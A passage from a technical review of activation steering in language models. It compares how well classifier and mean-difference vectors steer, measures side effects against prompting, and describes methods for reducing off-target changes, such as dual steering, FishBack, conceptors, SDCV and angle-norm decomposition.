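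One predictor of how well steering worked was the distance between the two classes along the mean difference, measured as the gap between their averages divided by the standard deviation within a class. Datasets with a larger gap had larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering backfired. For bell-shaped classes with equal spread, a gap of 3 standard deviations corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.98. In this sense, detection predicts steering when the detector uses the same direction as the steering vector.

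The other predictor was agreement among the individual pairs, and datasets with higher agreement were easier to steer. Each pair of answers gives a difference vector, and agreement is the average cosine similarity between these vectors and their mean. If two pairs give (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2), their mean is (1, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with it. If the pairs instead give (0.2, 1) and (0.2, −1), the mean is (0.2, 0) and the cosine similarities are only 0.20, so the mean is a poor match for the direction of either vector.

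However, disagreement also shortens the steering vector. In the example, the mean has a length of 1 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, although the individual differences are equally long. The study added each mean difference at its original length, so datasets with low agreement tended to get a weaker push. This could account for some of the correlation between agreement and effect size. The correlation between agreement and the share of questions that moved the wrong way is more convincing, because the length of a small push doesn't affect the direction of the change.

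An ordinary classifier's accuracy would not have shown which datasets were hard to steer. Even for the nine least steerable datasets, the two classes hardly overlapped along the weights of a logistic regression, so accuracy would have been near its ceiling for every dataset. This is unsurprising, because each classifier was trained on 1,000 examples with 4,096 dimensions, and the study measured the overlap on those same examples. However, the gap between the classes still tended to be smaller in datasets that were harder to steer.

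In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors with mean differences at layer 15. They found no relationship between how separated the positive and negative examples were and how strongly the responses showed the behavior (a correlation of −0.045). This seems to contradict the finding about separation, but the studies don't test quite the same claim. Bas and Novak measured separation by the size of the mean difference, without dividing by the spread within each class, so two classes could have distant means and still overlap heavily. They also scored free-form text with an LLM judge, whereas the 36-dataset study compared two answer tokens.

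The type of behavior was a better predictor in their study. On a scale from 0 to 100, steering scored 90.8 for personality traits, slightly above the 87.9 from prompting the same model. For public figures such as Marie Curie, it scored only 51.4, compared with 89.1 for prompting. Bas and Novak conclude that steering can strengthen a general tendency but cannot supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. That is plausible, but they steered at only one layer, and another might have worked better for public figures. The high scores for traits should also be read with some caution, because the steered answers averaged only 44 out of 100 for relevance across all behaviors.

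### Predicting the effect on a single prompt

A vector that works on average can still have the opposite effect on individual prompts. In the 36-dataset study, steering made the intended answer less likely on about a third of questions. These "anti-steerable" examples made up between 3% and 50% of the questions, depending on the dataset.

Better training prompts did not solve the problem. The study tested seven formats, some with explicit instructions or worked examples, and 29% to 43% of questions still moved the wrong way. The vectors from different formats had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet they tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets, though much less consistently on the same individual questions. A question that moves the wrong way with one vector may therefore move the right way with another, so being anti-steerable is not a fixed property of the question.

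The classifier's confidence also didn't identify which prompts would benefit from steering. In the medical study, the correlation between the classifier's score on a question and the effect of steering on it was −0.002. The score describes where the hidden state lies before steering, but the effect also depends on how the later layers respond. Steering hardly helped on average in this study, so the correlation might be higher for a concept that steers well. For now, the reliable way to find out how steering affects a prompt is to run the prompt with and without the vector.

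High accuracy on held-out data is a good reason to test a layer and a direction for steering, but it doesn't justify using the vector untested. The test should also include the mean difference at the same layer and a few other layers, including later ones where the classifier is no more accurate. The results should include the share of prompts that moved the wrong way, because an average can hide them.

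## How much unrelated content does steering change in practice?

Steering strong enough to clearly change the intended concept usually changes other things too. No steering method yet adds a concept more strongly than a good prompt without also lowering scores on tests of general ability more than the prompt does. In conversation, steering toward one behavior also changes a third to a half of the other behaviors researchers have measured, though most of these changes are small.

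### Side effects compared with prompting

SteerScope, the test suite from *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compares 23 methods on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The methods include mean differences, classifier weights, vectors trained to make the model write about a concept, fine-tuning and prompting. The suite uses the 500 concepts from AXBENCH, but the slower tests cover only 50 of them.

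The composite side effect averages the losses on eleven measures, so a composite of 0.10 means an average loss of 10% of a measure's scale. For most methods with an adjustable strength, the composite rises with the concept score. On both models, every steering method that beat prompting on the concept score also had a larger composite side effect than prompting did. The prompt was an instruction that another language model wrote for each concept.

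A-PSR, a recent method, uses a trained steering direction at every layer and a gate that adjusts the steering strength for each token. On the 0-to-2 scale, it raised the concept score by 1.20 points in the smaller model and 1.30 in the larger one, with composite costs of 0.11 and 0.12, respectively.

Most of this loss would not show up in AXBENCH, which measures only relevance and fluency. The composite loss of 0.12 is an average over eleven measures, so the total is 1.32. In a separate test of 50 concepts on Gemma-2-9B, A-PSR lowered relevance by 0.20 points and fluency by 0.10. Dividing by the two-point scale gives losses of 0.10 and 0.05, or 0.15 in total. If the losses were similar in the main test, the other nine measures lost about 0.13 each on average.

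The comparison with prompting depends little on giving the eleven measures equal weight. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* repeats the comparison with a million random sets of weights. When all sets were equally likely, another method beat prompting on both the concept score and the side effects in fewer than 0.2% of sets. When most of the weight fell on a few measures, this happened in 11% of sets for the smaller model and 8% for the larger. Someone who cares about only one or two abilities may therefore find a steering method that beats prompting.

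The test of 50 concepts also allows a comparison between classifier weights and mean differences. This table shows changes relative to the unsteered model on English prompts, in points on the 0-to-2 scales:

| Method | 2B: concept gain | 2B: relevance loss | 2B: fluency loss | 9B: concept gain | 9B: relevance loss | 9B: fluency loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
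| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Mean difference | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Classifier weights | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Mean difference with shuffled labels | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Both simple vectors reduced relevance a lot compared with how much they raised the concept score. With the classifier weights, the loss in relevance was slightly larger than the gain in concept score in the smaller model, and about two thirds of the gain in the larger model. With the mean difference, the loss was a little over 0.8 times the gain in both models. Neither vector clearly preserves relevance better, because each did better in one model and they were not compared at equal concept gain.

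Each method ran at the strength that gave it the best combined AXBENCH score. For the classifier weights in Gemma-2-9B, this was the highest strength tested, so a higher one might have scored better. Shuffling the labels removed nearly all the good and bad effects of the mean difference vector, but the shuffled and original vectors may not have moved the hidden states equally far.

### Prompts in other languages

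SteerScope also tests these vectors on instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, at the strength chosen for English. The target shift mostly persists in these languages, but the side effects grow. Among the 13 methods with a large enough effect in English on Gemma-2-2B, relevance loss was greater in the other languages for 11 and fluency loss for 9. On Gemma-2-9B, relevance loss was greater for 14 of 15 methods and fluency loss for 10.

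The two simple vectors did especially badly in the smaller model. Both added as much of the concept in other languages as in English, but with the mean difference, relevance loss rose from 0.27 to 0.61 points and fluency loss from 0.26 to 0.58. With classifier weights, relevance loss rose from 0.12 to 0.41 and fluency loss from 0.12 to 0.39. Prompting's relevance loss rose only from 0.11 to 0.20. The strength used in English may be too high for other languages, but this can't be determined from a test with only one strength.

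SteerScope's summary measure, retention, can be high despite this damage. Retention is the gain in the combined AXBENCH score in the other languages divided by the gain in English. On Gemma-2-9B, classifier weights had the highest retention of any method, 1.23, even though their relevance loss more than doubled. Their concept gain also rose, from 0.23 to 0.35, and this has a large effect on the combined score because any response without the concept scores zero.

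### Adjustable strength

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* argues that steering is useful because its strength can be adjusted, unlike a prompt's. With steering, users can choose a stronger effect than the prompt gives if they accept the side effects.

Rewording the prompt can also strengthen its effect, but less precisely. SteerScope includes a blunter prompt that tells the model to bring in the concept even where it makes no sense. In Gemma-2-9B, this prompt raised the concept score by 1.45 points, slightly more than A-PSR did, but lowered relevance by 0.51 points, compared with 0.20 for A-PSR. In Gemma-2-2B, the blunter prompt added less of the concept than the tailored prompt did. Steering therefore seems to offer an advantage for users who want a very strong effect.

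At low strengths, some vectors even improve scores on unrelated tests, such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When the researchers reversed the vectors in Gemma-2-2B, the gains disappeared or became losses. The gains probably depend on how the particular concept interacts with the ability being tested, because if any small disturbance helped, the reversed vectors should have helped too.

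Users can also limit the loss of capability in advance. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) selects mean-difference interventions that change a behavior as much as possible within such a limit, then checks them on new data. With a 1% limit, only 37.5% of the settings that used any steering passed the checks on both behavior and capability. With a 3% limit, 72.7% passed, and raising the limit to 5% added little.

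The changes in behavior carried over well to the new data, with a correlation of 0.945, so most failures probably came from capability losses above the limit. A 1% limit may be too close to the noise in the capability tests. Settings that met the limit could still damage abilities that those tests don't measure.

### Which other behaviors change?

General ability tests don't show whether a model steered to be more thorough also becomes less friendly. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured such effects among 67 behaviors, including empathy, humor, citing sources and giving minimal answers, in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. Its steering vectors were mean differences, so the results may not apply to vectors made from classifier weights.

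The study built each vector from about 50 pairs of prompts, scaled it to length one and added it to every token at one layer near the middle of the model. It kept only vectors that reliably changed the behavior they targeted, which left 52, 52 and 47 vectors for the three models. Behaviors without such a vector were still included as possible side effects.

For each vector, they found the widest range of strengths at which the text did not break down. They steered at five strengths across this range and generated four responses to each of 96 prompts at each strength. The prompts covered tasks such as coding, emotional support and creative writing, because a behavior can change only where it could appear. An LLM judge scored every response from 1 to 4 on all but three behaviors, which it scored as yes or no.

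For each prompt and behavior, they fitted a straight line to the 20 scores. Its slope is

Σ(α − ᾱ)s / Σ(α − ᾱ)²,

where α is the steering strength of a response, ᾱ the average strength and s the judge's score. Averaging the slopes over prompts gives one entry in a matrix, with a row for each vector and a column for each behavior.

They converted each slope into a change in score by multiplying it by the width of the range of steering strengths. Suppose the average scores are 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 2.4 at strengths of −0.02, −0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.02. The slope is 10 and the width is 0.04, so the change is 0.4 points. That is the difference between steering fully away from the behavior and steering fully toward it. Compared with no steering, the change in either direction is only 0.2 points.

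Ong and colleagues found significant side effects for 33% of the pairs in Gemma-3-4B, 49% in Gemma-3-12B and 50% in Qwen2.5-7B, after correcting for the number of tests. Each vector changed about 22 to 33 other behaviors. The median significant change was 0.20 points in the smallest model and 0.25 in the others. Compared with no steering, the changes were roughly half as large. The median over all pairs would be lower, because changes below about 0.10 points were usually too small to detect.

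Some side effects were much larger. In the two larger models, a tenth of the significant changes exceeded about 0.76 points. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward clear explanations of policy raised initiative by 1.09 points.

Random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. This control used only one random seed and six combinations of vector and behavior, but its effects were so much smaller than the main results that noise is unlikely to explain them. When Ong and colleagues rebuilt the matrix separately from each half of the prompts, the rank correlation between the two versions was 0.73 to 0.86.

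The scores for individual behaviors are less certain. A second LLM judge from another model family largely agreed with the first, with a rank correlation of 0.93. But when one of the researchers rated responses for 15 behaviors without seeing the judge's scores, the correlation with the judge ranged from 0.30 to 1.00 and met the researchers' standard of 0.70 for only four.

### One common axis

Many of these side effects are parts of the same change. In all three models, a single axis from elaborate to terse answers accounts for about 64% of the variance in the matrix. Moving toward the elaborate end brings more examples, explanation and initiative, and fewer minimal or punchy answers.

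On a single axis, such as how elaborate answers are, each vector has one number for how far it moves the model, and each behavior has one for how strongly it responds. Multiplying the two gives the predicted change in the behavior. If a vector moves the model by 0.5 and the response of minimal answers is −0.8, the predicted change in minimal answers is −0.4 points. A vector that makes answers more elaborate can therefore produce dozens of significant side effects through one underlying shift.

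This pattern is unlikely to come from the judge giving similar scores to related behaviors, because the strongest common pattern in unsteered responses accounted for only about 9% to 10% of the variance. Response length matters more, since how far a vector moved the model along the axis correlated at 0.93 to 0.94 with how much it changed response length. But length alone explained only 11% to 19% of the variance in side effects, so the axis also reflects changes in what the answers contain.

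After Ong and colleagues removed the axis, most of the effect remained for about half of the significant pairs. A check on answer length would catch many side effects of steering, but it would miss these remaining effects.

### Why similar vectors can have different side effects

In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model admit more uncertainty, but steering toward admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. A common way to predict such side effects is to compare steering vectors by cosine similarity. Under this method, if the vectors for two behaviors point in similar directions, steering toward either one should increase the other.

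Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Most of these reversals held up when Ong and colleagues tested each pair separately, including all 39 in Gemma-3-4B. The cosine similarity between two vectors is the same in either order, so it must predict the wrong sign for one of the two effects in each reversed pair.

Cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variance in side effects on behaviors left out of the fit, and the best of several adjusted versions explained 23%. Reversals can't be the only reason these figures are low, because at least 74% of the pairs with two significant effects had matching signs. Cosine similarity only compares two steps, but a side effect also depends on how later layers process a step and how the model expresses the other behavior. A vector with low similarity to the refusal direction may therefore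 still change how the model handles harmful requests.

### Forecasting the direction of a side effect

Ong and colleagues propose a forecast that represents the behavior to steer by its steering vector, v, and each possible side effect by a linear classifier. They train each classifier to predict the judge's score from hidden states four to five layers after the steering layer. They also fit a linear map, W, that predicts those later hidden states from the ones at the steering layer. For each model, they fit the classifiers and W on 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered responses.

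The map carries the steering vector to the later layer, and the classifier weights, r, give the predicted side effect:

(Wv)·r.

Suppose the steering vector is v = (1, 0) and the classifier is r = (−0.2, 0.8). Applying the classifier directly to v gives −0.2, so the predicted change is a decrease. If W turns v into (0.9, 0.5), the forecast becomes 0.9 × (−0.2) + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.22, an increase. Swapping the steered and measured behaviors can also change the forecast, because the vector and the classifier have different roles.

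The method was tested by forecasting each vector's side effects without using that vector's own measurements. In the 10% of cases with the largest predicted effects, the forecast had the right sign 68%, 78% and 71% of the time in the three models, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign.

Plain cosine similarity did nearly as well by this measure, with 66%, 75% and 67% of signs correct in the cases it flagged itself. The differences were not statistically significant. The new forecast was more clearly better at ranking all the side effects of a new vector. Its average rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. The new forecast also works for behaviors that have no effective steering vector.

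The forecast still relies on some steering measurements, because Ong and colleagues chose the ridge penalty for the map using measured side effects of other behaviors. With one fixed penalty, the ranking correlations were 0.27, 0.33 and 0.35, so the chosen penalty helped mainly in the two Gemma models.

The size of a side effect depends mostly on the affected behavior. Some behaviors respond to almost any steering vector, so their average response to other vectors identifies the largest effects better than the forecast does. But calculating those averages requires the measurements that the forecast is meant to replace. The forecast flagged only about a fifth of the largest effects, although it predicted the right sign for at least 90% of those it flagged. This makes it more useful for deciding what to test than for ruling out side effects.

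Most of the error came from the classifiers rather than the map. When the researchers steered the model and gave the classifiers the actual change in the later hidden states, the ranking correlations were still only 0.33 to 0.45. A classifier's AUROC on ordinary text was not consistently related to how well it forecast side effects. Classifiers fitted to measured side effects reached correlations of 0.65 to 0.70, so the later hidden states contain useful information that the ordinary classifiers miss.

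### Steering summaries

Off-target shift is easier to check in summaries because readers can compare their claims with the original text. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) used mean-difference vectors to change the topic, sentiment, toxicity or readability of summaries of chats, news articles and scientific papers. They tested 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

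Steering one of these properties generally left the other three unchanged until the text broke down, usually at strengths above 2. The exception was that steering toward toxicity also made summaries more negative. This effect was again asymmetric, since steering toward negative sentiment did not make summaries more toxic.

This looks better than the results for 67 behaviors, but Braun and colleagues measured only four properties, which are less closely related to one another than behaviors such as initiative and giving examples. The prompts also asked for a fixed number of sentences, which probably limited how much more elaborate the answers could become.

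The content could change even when scores on the other properties stayed stable. As the steering strength increased, the models first invented facts that fit the intended tone, then repeated words associated with it. They invented facts more often when steered for sentiment than for readability. In one example, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model summarized an article about criticism of the airline Finnair. When steered toward positive sentiment at strength 1.5, the model wrote that people had praised the airline, which a sentiment classifier would count as a success.

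Braun and colleagues also had an LLM judge score 250 summaries at each strength as they steered readability. On a scale from 0 to 1, the averages were:

| Steering strength | Simplicity | Faithfulness to the source | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

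Steering at a strength of 0.5 produced nearly all the gain in simplicity, with almost no loss of faithfulness or fluency. Higher strengths made the summaries no simpler but much less faithful and fluent. The unsteered summaries were already fairly simple, so steering could not simplify them much further. Steering in the opposite direction, at a strength of −1, lowered simplicity from 0.80 to 0.17, while faithfulness fell only to 0.89 and fluency to 0.94.

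Strong steering did less harm in larger models. Prompting hardly affected the quality of the summaries, but in the smaller models it usually gave less control than steering. With both, weaker steering was enough. In Gemma 3 12B, steering at strength 0.5 with a matching instruction changed sentiment about as much as steering alone at 1.5.

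## How can steering be made to change less unrelated content?

The most direct way to change less unrelated content is to choose a steering vector by how much it changes the model's predictions, instead of by its length. On three verb-form concepts in two 8-billion-parameter models, this roughly halved off-target KL divergence compared with adding a mean-difference vector. Researchers have also filtered the data used to build the vector, controlled the length of the steered hidden state, and steered only the prompts that a classifier flags, with smaller or less consistent gains. These experiments only compare steering methods with each other, so they don't show that steering changes less unrelated content than a good prompt does.

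### Dual steering at the last layer

In their 2026 paper on softmax, Park and colleagues look for coordinates in which adding a classifier's weights is not a type mismatch. At the last layer, where token y has the output vector u_y and the logit h·u_y, they describe the model's prediction by its average output vector,

φ(h) = Σ P(y|h) u_y,

where P(y|h) is the probability of token y. In dual steering, they add the classifier's weights to this average and look for the hidden state that produces the result:

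φ(h′) = φ(h) + tw,

where t sets the size of the change.

Suppose a model can continue "He is my" with only one of three words. The log-odds of "mother" over "father" equal the first entry of the hidden state, so the classifier direction for "female" is w = (1, 0).

| Next word | Output vector | Before | Adding w to the hidden state | Dual steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| father | (0, 0) | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
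| mother | (1, 0) | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| friend | (1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Both methods raise the share of "mother" within the pair from 0.2 to 0.8. But adding w to the hidden state raises the logit of "friend" as much as that of "mother", because their output vectors have the same first entry. Dual steering moves the average output vector from (0.6, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.5). Only "friend" contributes to the second entry, so keeping that entry at 0.5 keeps the probability of "friend" at 0.5. To do this, dual steering lowers the second entry of the hidden state by half as much as it raises the first.

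Park and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Among all hidden states with a given classifier score, if one has the smallest KL divergence from the original prediction, then dual steering leads to it. The proof uses the fact that at the last layer

KL = A(h′) − A(h) − φ(h)·(h′ − h),

where A is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits. The gradient of A is φ, so the gradient of the KL divergence with respect to h′ is φ(h′) − φ(h). At the minimum, no move that keeps the classifier score fixed can reduce the KL divergence, so this gradient must be a multiple of w.

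That result covers the total KL divergence, which includes the intended change. Extending the theorem to off-target KL requires two more assumptions. First, for every hidden state, the classifier score alone must determine the concept's probability. Second, the concept must have the same odds in every word pair, so that "mother" is as likely relative to "father" as "aunt" is relative to "uncle". The total then splits into a concept part and an off-target part, as in the earlier five-word example. Fixing the classifier score fixes the concept part, so minimizing the total also minimizes the off-target part.

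Ordinary addition also solves a minimization problem, but with the two distributions in the opposite order. Its objective multiplies the concept's KL by the probability of the pairs after steering instead of before it. Moving probability to unrelated words can therefore make the total smaller, which explains how words like "friend" can gain probability.

MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches captions to images, shows a similar effect. Halfway between the hidden states for "a black dog" and "a white dog", it favors pictures of black-and-white dogs, which partly fit both captions. Averaging in the dual coordinates instead gives a mixture of the two original predictions. A straight path between two hidden states can therefore produce outputs that neither endpoint favors.

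### The regularized update

Not every vector is a possible average of output vectors. In the three-word example, the average always lies inside the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), so adding too much of w gives an average that no hidden state can produce. Park and colleagues therefore take many small steps. A small step v changes the average output vector by approximately Cov v, where Cov is the covariance matrix of the output vectors under the model's current next-token probabilities. They solve

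(Cov + αI)v = w,

scale v to length one, take a short step along it, recompute Cov and repeat. Here α is a small positive constant, not the steering strength. In the three-word example with α = 0, the first step points along (1, −0.8) and the last along (1, −0.2), so the best direction changes during steering.

The constant α is necessary because Cov carries little information when the model is confident. If nearly all the probability is on "father" and "uncle", the likely output vectors hardly vary between male and female, so Cov alone gives no usable step. Adding αI lets the update move toward less confident predictions until female words have enough probability for Cov to guide it. A very large α would reduce the method to ordinary addition.

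The causal inner product from the 2023 paper also uses an inverse covariance of the output vectors, but it weights every token in the vocabulary equally, while dual steering weights tokens by their probability in the current context. Dual steering therefore takes more computation, so for Gemma-3-4B, whose vocabulary has about 262,000 tokens, Park and colleagues use only the 20,000 most probable tokens at each step.

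Dual steering was tested on Gemma-3-4B with three changes of verb form and with English to French, and on MetaCLIP-2 with changes such as blue to red and dog to cat. At the same concept probability, it generally preserved the total probability of the pairs better than ordinary addition and had a lower off-target KL and rank change. In one example, when the caption "a photo of one cat" was steered toward "dog" with ordinary addition, a picture of a cat and a dog together became the best match partway through. Dual steering moved probability from pictures of cats to matching pictures of dogs.

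The directions in these tests were mean differences, computed from either hidden states or average output vectors. Both kinds separated the classes well, but the tests don't show how dual steering works with the weights of a trained classifier. The theorem also assumes that the classifier score fully determines the concept probability, but dual steering usually gave a lower probability than ordinary text with the same score. The method still had fewer side effects, but it works only at the last layer, while most researchers steer earlier ones.

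### Carrying the correction back to earlier layers

At an earlier layer, the side effects of a push depend on how the remaining layers transform it. At a fixed K, the best direction v maximizes the ratio from Luo and colleagues, v·g / √(vᵀFv), where g is the gradient of the target score and F is the Fisher information. This ratio has the same form as the one that defines the Fisher discriminant, so the same derivation gives v ∝ F⁻¹g.

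*FishBack* calculates this direction separately for each context. It uses

F = JᵀHJ and g = Jᵀw,

where H is the covariance matrix that dual steering calls Cov, w is a mean difference at the last layer, and J is the Jacobian, which describes how a small change at the steered layer alters the last hidden state. At the last layer itself, J is the identity and the direction becomes H⁻¹w, which is the dual steering step without regularization.

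The correction can matter a lot because predictions are far more sensitive to some directions than to others. In GPT-2 Small, the effective number of directions that affect the prediction was 2% to 17% of the 768 dimensions, depending on the layer. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, it was only about three to six out of 4,096, though this estimate considered only the 50 strongest directions.

In practice, moving along F⁻¹g can raise the concept so slowly that reaching the target would require moving very far. *FishBack* therefore gives each step a fixed component along g and uses F⁻¹g only for the part perpendicular to g. It takes up to 30 such steps, so the theorem explains the idea behind the method but does not exactly describe the vector it adds.

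The experiments covered three verb forms, such as changing "run" to "runs". Each method steered the concept's probability to 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the comparison used the off-target KL at those levels. Against five individual steering methods, the median reduction was a factor of 1.4 to 6.5 in GPT-2 Small and 1.8 to 3.6 at the early and middle layers of the two larger models. This table gives the off-target KL of several alternatives as a multiple of the new method's:

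| Alternative | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| Inference-Time Intervention | 2.01 | 3.08 | 3.61 |
| Activation Addition | 6.52 | 3.50 | 2.93 |
| Same procedure, using g alone | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |
| Best of the five methods in each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |

The row for g alone shows how much the correction helps, since the procedure is otherwise the same. In GPT-2 Small, removing the correction raised off-target KL by only 30%. In the larger models, the correction's benefit was no longer statistically significant about three quarters of the way through the layers.

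These are medians, and the mean difference did better in about 30% of cases. A case counted only if both methods reached all four probability levels. For the comparison with the mean difference, this left 332 of 600 cases in GPT-2 Small, 142 of 300 in Llama and 223 of 600 in Qwen. The results therefore provide little evidence about the contexts that were hardest to steer.

The off-target measure is also narrower than the one Park and colleagues use. It considers only words outside the concept's pairs and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. In the earlier five-word example of off-target KL, "friend" is the only such word, so its rescaled probability is always 1, and the measure would show no side effect from the leaky push that doubled its original probability. The reductions therefore show that the method disturbs the balance among unrelated words less, but not how much probability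 moves from the pairs to unrelated words.

The amount of computation is another obstacle. For the larger models, *FishBack* approximates F without computing it in full, but steering a single next-token prediction still takes the equivalent of about 340 partial runs through the model. Repeating this for every token would make long responses very slow, whereas a fixed vector takes one addition per token.

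### A matrix instead of a vector

A cheaper geometric remedy replaces the added vector with a matrix that keeps some directions of the hidden state and shrinks others. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, collect hidden states from texts at both ends of a concept, such as positive and negative reviews. They compute R, the average of hhᵀ, and then

C = R(R + a⁻²I)⁻¹,

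where a larger a keeps more directions. If a is 10, the matrix keeps 99% of the hidden state's component along a direction where R has an eigenvalue of 1, but only half where the eigenvalue is 0.01. One version of the method replaces h with a multiple of Ch, and a gentler version mixes Ch with the original h.

A setting counted as broken if its responses were on average more than twice as long as the unsteered ones, which usually meant repetitive or incoherent text. The gentler version broke down in 13% of settings, adding a mean difference in 30%, full replacement in 38%, and adding the plain average of the concept's hidden states in 58%. The gentler version was therefore the most stable, but full replacement usually steered more strongly.

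On 500 new prompts, the matrix made Gemma-2-2B's responses score higher for sentiment than the unsteered ones 68% of the time, and either added vector did so 56% of the time. However, the aim was to bring out sentiment in general, not to make text more positive. The mean difference was also unusual because it compared texts from both ends of the concept with random sentences. The results may therefore not apply to steering from negative to positive. Response length is also a crude check because it can't reveal an invented fact in a fluent answer.

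### Filtering the data behind the vector

Some side effects come from the training texts, which differ in more than the concept. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, try to reduce the influence of these other differences. Their method, SDCV, uses a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features for Llama-3.1-8B. It runs the training hidden states through the autoencoder and scores each feature by

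|a₊ − a₋| / (σ₊² + σ₋²),

where a₊ and a₋ are the feature's average activations with and without the concept, and σ₊² and σ₋² are the variances. It multiplies the activations of the k highest-scoring features by a factor m between 10 and 100, leaves the rest unchanged and rebuilds the hidden state. The researchers then train a classifier or compute a mean difference on the rebuilt states. They add the resulting vector to ordinary hidden states, so steering itself doesn't require the autoencoder.

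Although the paper describes this as denoising, SDCV doesn't remove anything. If dⱼ is the direction of feature j, the new mean difference is

Δμ + (m − 1) Σ (a₊ⱼ − a₋ⱼ)dⱼ,

where the sum covers the selected features. The original Δμ is still there with all its noise, but with m = 20 the selected features count 20 times as much as before.

For a classifier, the effect of amplifying the selected features depends on the regularization penalty. With no penalty, training could cancel the amplification by shrinking the weights on those features. With a strong penalty, the classifier direction is close to the difference between the class means after amplification, so the selected features get more weight. The results of testing SDCV with a classifier therefore depend partly on how the classifier was regularized.

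Zhao and colleagues tested six datasets, including agreement with users, political speeches and Amazon reviews, with 50 prompts for each. They measured success by how much steering raised the share of responses that showed the intended behavior. They also rated the relevance of the successful responses from 0 to 10. The averages over the six datasets for Llama-3.1-8B are:

| Vector | Success without SDCV | Success with SDCV | Relevance without SDCV | Relevance with SDCV |
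|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier weights | 9.7 points | 18.7 points | 7.05 | 6.90 |
| Mean difference | 19.0 points | 25.7 points | 7.29 | 7.20 |

SDCV nearly doubled the success of steering with classifier weights, but only to the level of an unfiltered mean difference. Gains on individual datasets ranged from 4 to 14 points for the classifier and from 2 to 16 for the mean difference, and with 50 prompts, 2 points is one response. SDCV's k and m were also chosen from up to 35 combinations, which gave it more chances than the ordinary vectors to score well by luck, unless the choice was based on separate prompts.

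To test the explanation, they amplified the features that SDCV had not selected. This usually lowered the success rate, as expected if those features carry mostly noise, but in some settings it made no difference.

The evidence that filtering increases the target shift is stronger than the evidence that it reduces side effects. Relevance barely changed, and the ratings covered only responses that already showed the intended behavior. Using the filtered vector at a lower strength could give the same target shift with less damage, but this experiment didn't test that. The method also requires a sparse autoencoder trained for the model being steered.

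### Separating angle from length

Adding a steering vector changes both the direction and the length of a hidden state. Suppose a hidden state has a length of 50 and is perpendicular to the steering vector. Adding a steering vector of length 50 gives it a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the vector and a length of 71. If the hidden state has a length of 250, adding the same vector gives a cosine similarity of only 0.20 and a length of 255. The same steering strength can therefore produce very different changes from token to token.

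Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, control the two effects separately with

h′ = βr[γs + √(1 − γ²)p].

Here r is the original length of the hidden state h, s is the steering vector scaled to length one, and p is a unit vector along the part of h perpendicular to s. The user chooses γ, the cosine of the angle between the steered state and s, while β multiplies the length. With β = 1, the formula rotates the hidden state without changing its length.

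They first tested whether concept information is in the direction or the length of a model's hidden states. They trained linear classifiers for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Classifiers given hidden states scaled to length one were nearly as accurate as those given the original states, while classifiers given only the length did little better than chance. For these concepts, the information is almost entirely in the direction.

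The length of the steered state still affected the rest of the output. Aparin and Gaintseva compared the rotation with an addition whose strength they adjusted for each token to reach the same γ, so the two steered states differed only in length. At high γ, the rotation lowered MMLU scores and raised perplexity on Wikipedia text much more than the addition did. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text.

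Changing β alone gave the clearest result. At γ = 0.7, raising β to 1.2, which makes the hidden state 20% longer, reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and changed scores on the target tasks by at most about 2.5 percentage points. No larger β was tested, so a higher value might do better.

They suggest that as the concept takes up more of a fixed-length hidden state, less room is left for other information. The arithmetic fits this explanation. For a hidden state that starts out perpendicular to s, rotating to γ = 0.7 shrinks everything outside the concept direction to 71% of its original size. With β = 1.2, that part shrinks only to 86%. Ordinary addition leaves it unchanged and makes the whole state 1.4 times as long.

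However, the change in length doesn't explain all the damage. When Aparin and Gaintseva used one strength for every token, restoring the original length after the addition made little difference. They steered only with mean differences and at one layer per model, three quarters of the way through, so the best combination of angle and length may be different for classifier weights or earlier layers. Even so, reporting the cosine and the change in length would be more informative than reporting α.

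### Steering only when a classifier flags the prompt

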